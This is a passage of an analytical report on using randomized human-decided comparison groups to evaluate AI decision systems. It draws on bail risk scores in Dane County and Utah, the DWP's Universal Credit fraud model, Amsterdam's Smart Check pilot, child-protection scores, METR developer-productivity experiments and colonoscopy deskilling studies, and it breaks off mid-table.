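Judges in Utah moved about 6 points closer to the recommendations, much as they had in Dane County. In Dane County, the score was harsher than the judges overall, but its effects toward bail and toward release nearly cancelled out. In Utah, the score was much more lenient than the judges. Those who had not seen it required cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 53% of all cases. The same scoring system therefore lowered the bail rate in Utah but left it unchanged in Dane County, so a court can't safely rely on a trial held elsewhere.

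It is harder to say whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the score. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types:

- Some would not reoffend whatever the judge decided.
- Some would reoffend only if released without cash bail.
- Some would reoffend only if the judge set cash bail, perhaps because of what jail does to their lives.
- Some would reoffend either way.

Cash bail prevents an offence only for the second type. To estimate average results, the researchers must assume that they recorded everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's later behaviour. In Utah, that assumption is more plausible than usual because they obtained the files the judges had used.

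The analysis then assigns a loss to each result. A release followed by a new offence has a loss of 1, and the other losses are set relative to that. Cash bail itself carries a loss, with an optional penalty for "regret" when the defendant would have behaved well without it. As the loss for cash bail rises, the analysis increasingly favours judges with the score. For other combinations of losses, it favours judges without the score or is inconclusive.

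A simpler calculation from the paper's figures shows that about 16.2% of defendants reoffended when judges had no score and 17.1% when they had one. The difference is 0.8 points with a margin of error of about 1.5, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the score spared about six people cash bail for every additional person who reoffended. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good exchange, so an organisation with a holdout should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before it sees which arm those weights favour.

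### Judges' use of scores can change over time

A trial that ends gives an average for the period it covered, and judges may later use the score differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found few studies that track such changes over time. One, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), examined a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The score's influence on judges fell over the years. Studies of bail in Kentucky, including Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), also found that the effects of scores faded or shifted as judges adapted. Neither state randomized access to the score, so other changes in the courts could explain part of the pattern.

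A fading effect is hard to detect even with randomization. In Dane County, the score raised agreement by 5.6 points in the interim data, with a standard error of 2.0. If the effect had halved the following year, the drop would have been 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, and the researchers would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Several years of data would show the trend more clearly, which is a reason to keep a comparison running.

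This kind of fading cannot happen in the AI arm of a pure holdout, since nobody there can ignore the system's decision. But many organisations let staff overrule an AI system. If staff do so more often each year, the gap between the arms can change while the system stays the same. These organisations should record every reversal along with the system's original decision, so that they can tell a change in how often staff overrule the system from a change in the system itself.

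It also matters who makes the decisions in the human arm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than an algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or other aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of future misconduct. The evidence is only suggestive because the study included so few judges.

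### The wider record

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. Their review is a synthesis, not an exhaustive search, and most of its evidence comes from the United States. They describe the Dane County study as the first field trial to randomize judges' access to an AI risk score.

The non-randomized evidence looks more favourable to scores. In a 2019 meta-analysis that the review discusses, Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that scores reduced both imprisonment and reoffending. The odds ratio for imprisonment was 0.63, which means that if 30% of defendants would have been jailed without a score, about 21% would be jailed with one. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.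 One possible reason for the contrast with Dane County is that places that adopt a score often make other reforms at the same time, as Dane County did.

Weak predictions may also limit what scores can do. Another review found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 across six pretrial tools. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who later fails than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 would rank three in ten such pairs wrongly. An AI agent that reads the whole file might predict much better, but we can't tell from these trials.

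### An answer six years later

The Dane County researchers had planned to publish their final report in mid-2022. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* records that the council heard the results in January 2024, more than six years after the first cases entered the trial. A lack of staff kept the council's subcommittees, including the one on pretrial reform, from meeting that year. Such delays are tolerable in a one-off evaluation, but a court using a holdout for ongoing monitoring would need outcomes sooner, and staff with the time and authority to act on them.

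## What have welfare and child protection agencies learned from comparison groups?

The court trials all had an end date, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits in Great Britain, uses a random comparison group in the daily running of a fraud model. This is the closest public example of a standing holdout, although the model only picks requests for review and people decide whether to refuse them. Amsterdam tested a similar model in 2023 but no longer had a comparison once the model went live. In American child protection, researchers have studied risk scores that advise the staff who handle reports of possible abuse.

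### How the UK's random group works

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022, a machine-learning model has estimated how likely each request is to be fraudulent before DWP pays it.

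An employee reviews each request that the model rates as high risk and approves or declines it. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), states that the model makes no automated decisions. This is true of refusals, which only a person can make, but DWP typically pays a request the same day without review if neither the model nor another fraud check flags it. For those requests, the model works much like an AI system that decides alone.

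DWP also sends its staff a random sample of the requests that the model rated as low risk, mixed in with the high-risk ones. According to a separate transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff see no risk rating and are not told that the model made the referral. Otherwise, they might look harder for a reason to refuse requests rated as high risk.

When the random sample includes a low-risk request, a person decides it without AI help, as in a human arm. Without the sample, DWP would review none of the requests that the model lets through, so it couldn't estimate the fraud the model misses. In the published comparison, though, nobody re-examines both groups later with better information, as the senior assessors do in the benefits office, so the comparison can't give an error rate for the model or for the staff.

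### What "three times more effective" means

DWP compares the share of high-risk requests that staff found to be fraudulent with the share in a random sample. In 2024–25, the share was 2.9 times as high among high-risk requests.

DWP built the random sample by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, the ratio could be at most 2, not 2.9, because the sample's refusal rate would be at least half the high-risk rate even if staff refused no low-risk requests. DWP may have matched the sample to the mix of all requests, either by reweighting it or by taking the same percentage of each group. The ratio therefore probably means that a request the model flags is 2.9 times as likely to be refused on review as a request picked at random.

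How much fraud the model catches depends on both that ratio and how many requests it flags. The share of fraud it catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags, so a model that flagged 1% of requests would catch only 2.9% of the fraud. DWP has withheld the number of requests the model flags, saying that publishing it could help fraudsters. But *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department's top official told MPs that staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year.

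Very different situations would fit these figures. The table treats the 1.4 million advances as if they were all the requests.

| If staff would refuse this share of all requests | Requests flagged a year | Flagged requests that staff approve | Share of refusable requests that the model catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 159,000 | 98.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 79,000 | 97% | 16% |
| 5% | 16,000 | 85.5% | 3% |

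In the first row, the model catches a third of the fraud but delays more than 150,000 genuine claimants a year. In the last row, it delays far fewer people but misses nearly all the fraud. The public doesn't know which row applies, but DWP should know roughly, because the random sample provides the figure in the first column.

Among flagged requests that staff approved, the median payment came one day later than for requests that no fraud check had picked out. That delay is short, but it can still be serious for someone who has no money for food.

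The random group is better evidence about the model than the fall in total fraud. Trendall reports that DWP estimated fraud in advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. Those ranges overlap, and DWP introduced several other controls in the same period. The model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, and the official credited the wider improvements with preventing far more. DWP did not say whether the model had saved more than it cost.

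Like a change in the gap in a holdout, a fall in this ratio could indicate that the model had become less accurate. If staff refuse 3% of a representative random sample, DWP would need about 3,700 randomly chosen requests in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ratio from 2.9 to 2. The transparency record lists a significant reduction in performance as a reason to retrain the model, but does not specify how large the reduction must be or how quickly DWP expects to notice it.

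### When staff decisions count as the truth

DWP counts a flagged request as correctly flagged if an employee refuses it. Employees will wrongly refuse some requests and miss some frauds. Hiding the risk rating stops them from treating the two groups differently because of it, but they can still make both kinds of error.

Mistakes by staff can also make the model look as if it has changed. Suppose 12% of flagged requests and 3% of random ones are fraudulent, so the true ratio is 4. If staff catch every fraud but also refuse 2% of genuine requests, they refuse 13.8% of the flagged group and 4.9% of the random group, and the measured ratio is 2.8. If a new manager makes them stricter and they refuse 5% of genuine requests, the ratio falls to 2.1. DWP might then retrain a model that was working as before. To rule this out, it would need experienced investigators to recheck some decisions from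 both groups, including approvals.

A more serious problem is that DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. If staff have been too quick to refuse people whose foreign documents are hard to verify, the model can learn to flag those people. The same staff may then refuse them again, and the comparison will count those refusals as successes for the model. Comparison with the random group therefore can't reveal a bias that is present in both the model's flags and the staff's decisions.

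### What the fairness analysis left out

To test whether the model treats groups differently, DWP compared how often it flags each group's requests with how often staff refuse the flagged requests. DWP expresses each rate as a ratio to a reference group's rate, and regards it as a good sign if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Multiplying the two ratios shows how often people in the group were both flagged and refused, relative to the reference group.

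| Group and reference group | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, against 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 | Consistent |
| Aged 55–65, against 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 | Inconsistent |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Consistent |

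The result for couples shows that DWP's test is poor. The model flagged couples nearly as often as single people, but staff refused flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people. Flagged couples were therefore much more likely to have genuine claims, which looks like over-referral. DWP counted the result as good because both ratios of couples to single people were below 1.

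The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Staff refused flagged requests from both nationality groups about equally often. This would be expected if a high score meant the same risk for both groups, but it could also happen if the model flagged too many non-UK nationals and staff were stricter with them. The published analysis of outcomes used only flagged requests, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

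Because the random sample includes requests that the model rated as low risk, DWP could have used it to estimate how often staff refuse each group's requests overall, and which groups' frauds the model misses. But the sample may have been too small. If non-UK nationals made a tenth of all requests, and staff would refuse 6% of theirs and 3% of everyone else's, DWP would need about 5,200 random cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, DWP would be comparing staff refusals, not proven fraud.

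British law protects nine characteristics against discrimination, but DWP could test only age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions on the others. An earlier analysis, from February 2024, reported disparities by disability and marital status. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the version of that analysis obtained by the campaign group Public Law Project, in which redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse.

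### Auditors, campaigners and unanswered questions

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, reviewed the 2025 results in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). It concluded that the model was flagging too many older claimants and non-UK nationals, but credited DWP with becoming more open. DWP said it would retrain the model, but also said that continuing to use it was reasonable and proportionate.

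Campaigners have been harsher. In evidence to MPs quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International wrote that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether such small savings justified the tool. Her point is strong, because on the figures above the refusals attributed to the model amount to less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid, and a high success ratio doesn't show that a tool is worthwhile if it rarely changes the outcome.

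Outsiders have been unable to check much of the reassurance about the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had shown the IMA, partly through classified data, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Leaving nationality out of the inputs does not guarantee equal treatment, because other facts about a claim can act as proxies for it. The 2.27 figure measures a difference in what the model does, whatever information it uses.

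DWP sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published in September. All the figures above predate it. A month later, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share of the referrals staff had upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. That may be accurate, because flagged advances go to staff for a decision before payment, but the reply contained none of the numbers the MP had asked for.

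### Two samples that nobody could compare

DWP also has a programme that reviews existing Universal Credit claims that seem likely to be wrong. In 2024–25, reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked. In the random sample that DWP uses to estimate fraud and error across the system, 24% of claims were wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean DWP would have found more errors by choosing claims at random.

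The National Audit Office explains that the comparison is unfair because the random sample counts any incorrect payment of 10p or more, while the targeted reviews look for larger errors. DWP therefore couldn't tell how well the targeting worked, even though it had a targeted group and a random group from the same benefit. It could have fixed this by recording the size of every error in both groups and counting only those above a common threshold.

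The same problem could recur soon. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing an AI model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The annual random sample would be a natural comparison group for the model, since DWP already pays for the work. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) shows that the share of Universal Credit spending that DWP overpaid fell from 9.7% to 8.5% in a year. That figure covers the whole benefit, so it can't by itself show whether a particular model helped.

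### Amsterdam measured its caseworkers first

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to take over the initial screening of welfare applications from caseworkers, who normally pass suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements or visit people at home. The model scored each application using 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. People still investigated the flagged applications and made the final decisions.

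Amsterdam measured the bias of its own staff, and DWP has not published such a measurement. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality.

To find this out, the city ran the model on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This kind of shadow decision let the city discover a serious fault before the model could harm anybody.

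Whether the model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for its first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

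Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Engineers retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors and more weight to those in which they had not. The difference by nationality almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

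### The pilot removed the comparison

From June to August 2023, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and the share of flags that proved justified was about the same as before. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project in November.

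Accounts differ on what people did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, may explain the difference. An enforcement employee checked each flagged application, and the staff who handled the others could still refer them for investigation. People therefore looked at the applications only after the model had sorted them, and no group went through the entire old process.

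As a result, the city could not explain what had gone wrong. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A low threshold could explain the extra flags but not the reversed bias, which now matched the caseworkers' old pattern of wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. The applicants might have changed, or the employees who judged the flags might have applied different standards from the experts in the earlier test. If half of the applications had gone to caseworkers in the same months, and the same investigators had judged the flags from both halves, a change in applicants or standards would have shown up in both.

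Part of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher among women would be 18.3%. That difference of 3.3 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 3.6 points. The city had good reason to worry that the model might be discriminating, but three months of applications were hardly enough to establish whether it was.

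A comparison group would also have been small. Caseworkers screening 800 applications and flagging 7% would have flagged 56. If the model had flagged 80 of its 800, and about half the flags in each group had been justified, the margin of error on the difference between the two success rates would have been about 17 percentage points. The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, which at the same pace would have reduced the margin to between 8 and 9 points, still too wide to confirm a modest improvement.

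Ending the pilot did not remove bias, because applications went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. It estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

DWP keeps a random group while the model runs, so it can follow changes over time, but it has not published how often its staff are wrong. Amsterdam knew a good deal about its caseworkers' mistakes, but only from an earlier period. A human-decided holdout would need both an ongoing comparison and an independent check on the human decisions in it.

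### A trial with an outcome that everyone shares

Selective labels are a serious problem in child protection, because an agency that doesn't investigate a report may never learn whether the child was safe.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomized trial in Colorado that gave child protection workers access to a risk score for some reports and not for others. The workers made every decision, so the trial tested the score as advice. In hospital records, children had fewer stays for injuries when workers had access to the score.

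Hospitals record serious injuries to children whether or not the agency opened an investigation, so the outcome is visible in both groups and doesn't depend on the judgment of the people being tested. DWP's comparison has neither advantage. Serious injuries are rare, however, and reflect only the worst harm. If 2% of children in one group had a hospital stay for an injury and AI advice cut this to 1.5% in the other, a trial would need nearly 11,000 children in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hospital records would also miss neglect that never leads to an injury, and the distress of families whom the agency investigates for no reason.

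As in the court trials, workers were free to ignore the score, so the result doesn't show how it would perform alone.

### Allegheny County and the faulty scores

Allegheny County introduced a screening tool to advise its hotline workers but did not randomize who saw its score. An evaluation for the county by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared decisions before and after the launch. It found a modest improvement in how accurately workers chose children for investigation, but the improvement weakened over time.

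Without randomization, the cause is unclear, as it is for the fading effects of risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky. Workers might have started paying less attention to the score, the score might have become less accurate, or the reports might have changed. Keeping a random share of calls without scores would have let the county check whether the reports had changed.

The county did learn something by accident when a technical fault fed wrong inputs to the tool, so that workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had other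 information, including the call.

The fault was not a planned experiment, and cases with faulty scores may have differed from other cases. Workers also followed some of the wrong scores, so the study does not show that people reliably catch such errors. But workers did prevent some of the harm, so a comparison of outcomes with and without the tool's advice would have understated how badly the tool was failing. If the tool had decided alone, a holdout would have had a larger gap to detect, but the county could have found the fault sooner by regularly recalculating a few scores from the original records.

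## Do the two arms stay separate, and do the people stay able and willing?

A holdout is informative only while the people in the human arm really work without AI, and work about as well as they did at the start. In the benefits office, caseworkers would have to go on deciding applications by hand for years while an agent did the same job much faster and many of them had AI tools on their own phones. Contamination is any influence of one arm on the other that makes the two more alike, or distorts the comparison in some other way. Contamination, fading skills and reluctant staff can each move the gap:

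| What happens | Human arm's measured error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers pick up the agent's habits | Moves towards the agent's | Shrinks towards zero |
| Caseworkers secretly use AI tools | Usually moves towards the tool's | Usually shrinks towards zero |
| The agent's work makes theirs harder | Rises | Falls, so the agent looks better |
| Their skills fade from disuse | Rises | Falls, so the agent looks better |
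| They resent the work and rush it | Rises | Falls, so the agent looks better |
| They take extra care because they know about the comparison | Falls | Rises, so the agent looks worse |
| They avoid or abandon the hardest files | Falls | Rises, so the agent looks worse |

A constant distortion does limited harm because it affects the baseline as much as later measurements. A growing distortion can hide a real decline in the agent, as when caseworkers get worse by the same amount, or it can make the agent seem to decline when it hasn't. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 6%, but caseworkers, who normally get 8% of files wrong, start secretly putting half their files through a tool as accurate as the agent. Their error rate falls to 7%, and the gap between the agent's rate and theirs rises from −2 to −1 percentage points, as if the agent had got worse.

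Extra care can have a similar effect when it wears off. Caseworkers who think the comparison will decide whether they keep their jobs may be unusually careful at first. If they relax after six months, their error rate rises and the gap falls, which could hide a decline in the agent's performance.

### METR's developers did not want to work without AI

METR has run two experiments with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. The AI assisted the developers and never decided alone, and METR measured time, not errors. But the tasks without AI worked much like a human arm, and the second experiment is an unusually well-documented case of such an arm breaking down.

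*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on the second experiment, which began in August 2025. Fifty-seven developers, with a median of ten years' experience, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first experiment. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned it to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The developers recorded how long each task took.

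| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, so taken at face value the data don't establish that AI saved any time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the true savings were larger than these estimates. It gives several reasons for distrusting its own figures:

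- More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.
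- Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks.
- Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while waiting, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.
- Some said that AI changed which tasks they attempted, or how good the finished work was.

Withholding a task causes a different problem from abandoning one. Developers withheld tasks before METR had assigned them to a condition, so the submitted tasks were still comparable between the two conditions but no longer represented the developers' usual work. Suppose AI would save a developer 10% of the time on 70 tasks and 60% on another 30, all equally long, for an average saving of 25%. If the developer withholds those 30, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, however many tasks METR collects.

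When developers abandon tasks after they have been assigned, they undermine the randomization. If they give up on the hardest tasks they have to do without AI, the ones they finish will tend to be easier, and AI will seem to save less time than it does.

Both problems bias the result against AI, and both are likely to grow as AI improves, because people give up more by working without it. A monitor that depended on such volunteers could show no change while the AI system was getting much better. METR notes that the problems seem to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers may be the most active users of AI.

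The benefits office has an advantage here over a software team that writes its own task list, because applications arrive whether or not caseworkers want them.

### What METR proposed, and what came next

METR listed six possible ways forward, three of which would keep some form of randomized comparison. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that more developers complied. It could give everyone a fixed task. Or it could randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. This last design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but those who disliked working without AI would be even more likely to stay away, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

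The other three are data on how developers use AI in practice, questionnaires, and tests of what AI agents can do by themselves. None of them would use a randomized comparison.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the published data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This fits METR's concern that developers withheld the tasks on which AI helps most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the most favourable ones in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose values that favoured a large saving and does not present 20% as a best guess. But the true figure could also be higher, because the adjustment relies on tasks that developers were willing to submit.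 It could miss withheld tasks with much larger savings, such as an issue that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 90%.

In November, METR gave every participant in a pilot eight hours of active work to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold tasks. But everyone used AI, so the pilot measured progress from one model to the next and can't show how people using either model compare with people working without AI. A fixed task also can't reveal drift in the work an organisation receives.

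Another difficulty is that AI changes which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes, with each document or code change taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. Measured on the old mix of four documents and four code changes, productivity rises by 33%. Measured on the new mix of four documents and eight code changes, it appears to rise by 50%. If AI makes code changes five times as fast and each originally took five hours, the two figures are 67% and 200%. Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in value lies somewhere between them.

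This matters for any holdout in which the organisation creates its own tasks. Once managers know that an agent can build a dashboard in minutes, they will ask for more dashboards, and a random share of those requests will go to people who need days. The AI arm's measured advantage will grow, partly because the organisation is asking for more of what AI does well.

Researchers without an unassisted group have to rely on much weaker evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long engineers' work would have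 taken without AI, and says the results fall short of causal evidence because it had no unassisted engineers for comparison.

### When the human arm uses AI anyway

The benefits office could forbid AI in the human arm, but some caseworkers would be tempted to break the rule. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence. It had an AI model guess each respondent's salary from their employer and location, and some answers exceeded a full salary. Caseworkers may also care less about AI than programmers do. Still, a rule against AI may be hard to enforce if following it makes the job much slower or duller.

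Even without any secrecy, AI use in a control group can weaken a trial. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that randomly gave 400 social scientists access to its coding agent, Claude Code. All the participants were new to coding agents, but many in the control group used AI in some form:

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group | Difference |
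|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 points |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

After six months, the researchers with access had started 14% more empirical projects but had not submitted or posted more papers. This is a fair estimate of the effect of offering Claude Code, but a much weaker guide to the effect of using AI. If the effect depended only on whether a researcher used AI for data cleaning, the comparison would show only about a tenth of it, because access changed whether they did so for only about one researcher in eleven. The overlap in AI use between the two groups may also grow. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October.

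If caseworkers in the human arm secretly use the agent, or a tool that makes the same mistakes, for a share c of their files, any change in the agent's error rate also affects that share of the human arm. The measured change in the gap between the arms is then only (1 − c) times the real one, and detecting the change takes 1/(1 − c)² times as many files.

| Files on which caseworkers secretly use AI | Measured change when the agent gets 3 points worse | Human-decided files needed per period |
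|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points | 1,570 |
| 10% | 2.7 points | 1,940 |
| 30% | 2.1 points | 3,200 |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 6,300 |

The office could correct for this if it knew c, but people who break a rule are unlikely to report it accurately. Caseworkers may also use a tool other than the office's agent. The human arm's error rate would then change whenever the supplier updated that tool, and the office might blame its own agent. If caseworkers do better with a tool than either they or the agent would do alone, their secret use of it will make the agent look worse than it is.

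### Borrowed habits and shared work

People can also pick up an AI system's habits and keep them when they work alone, much as judges adapted to risk scores. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after AI agents began contributing to their projects, and compared them with 228 developers from projects without agents. After the agents arrived, the developers tested their code somewhat more, and their descriptions of their own code changes became 77% longer. The developers may have been imitating the agents, or using an AI tool to write the descriptions. An organisation with a holdout would have the same trouble distinguishing learned habits from covert AI use.

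Awan also found that developers reviewed code faster, in less detail and more leniently than before. Reviews changed in the same way in the projects without agents, so the change probably reflected a wider trend. Without those projects as controls, researchers could have blamed the agents.

If caseworkers learn good habits from the agent, their error rate falls and the gap rises. If they learn bad ones, the gap can hide a serious problem. For example, the agent might start counting student grants as income, and caseworkers who had seen its decisions might assume this was the new policy. Both arms would then wrongly refuse the same kinds of students, and the gap would not change.

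The arms can also affect each other through shared work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms introduced AI agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. In a holdout, human-written code would wait in the same queue as the agent's. Both arms would be delayed, so comparing their speeds would not capture the slowdown caused by using the agent. If overloaded reviewers became less careful, more mistakes would get through in both arms.

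A shared codebase also mixes the two arms, because people in the human arm have to build on code the agent wrote. If that code is confusing, they will make more mistakes, and the agent will look better by comparison. The benefits office could have the same problem with returning applicants. If the agent recorded someone's income wrongly last year, a caseworker who relies on that record this year may repeat the error.

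### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor decides what to do about them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days but not others.

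| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that compared only the second and third rows would show detection about 3 points higher with AI. But doctors using AI still detected adenomas at a rate about 3 points lower than they used to without it, as the first row shows. Both 3-point differences are within the margin of error, but they show how an accurate, randomized comparison could mislead an organisation. If AI has made the human arm worse, the AI system can look helpful even though both arms do worse than before.

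Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier colonoscopy trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can judge this without checking whether the unassisted doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The study is far from conclusive, because it compared two periods and other things changed between them. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 in about the same length of time, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether chance alone determined which of the later patients went without AI. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest,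 which might partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

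| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
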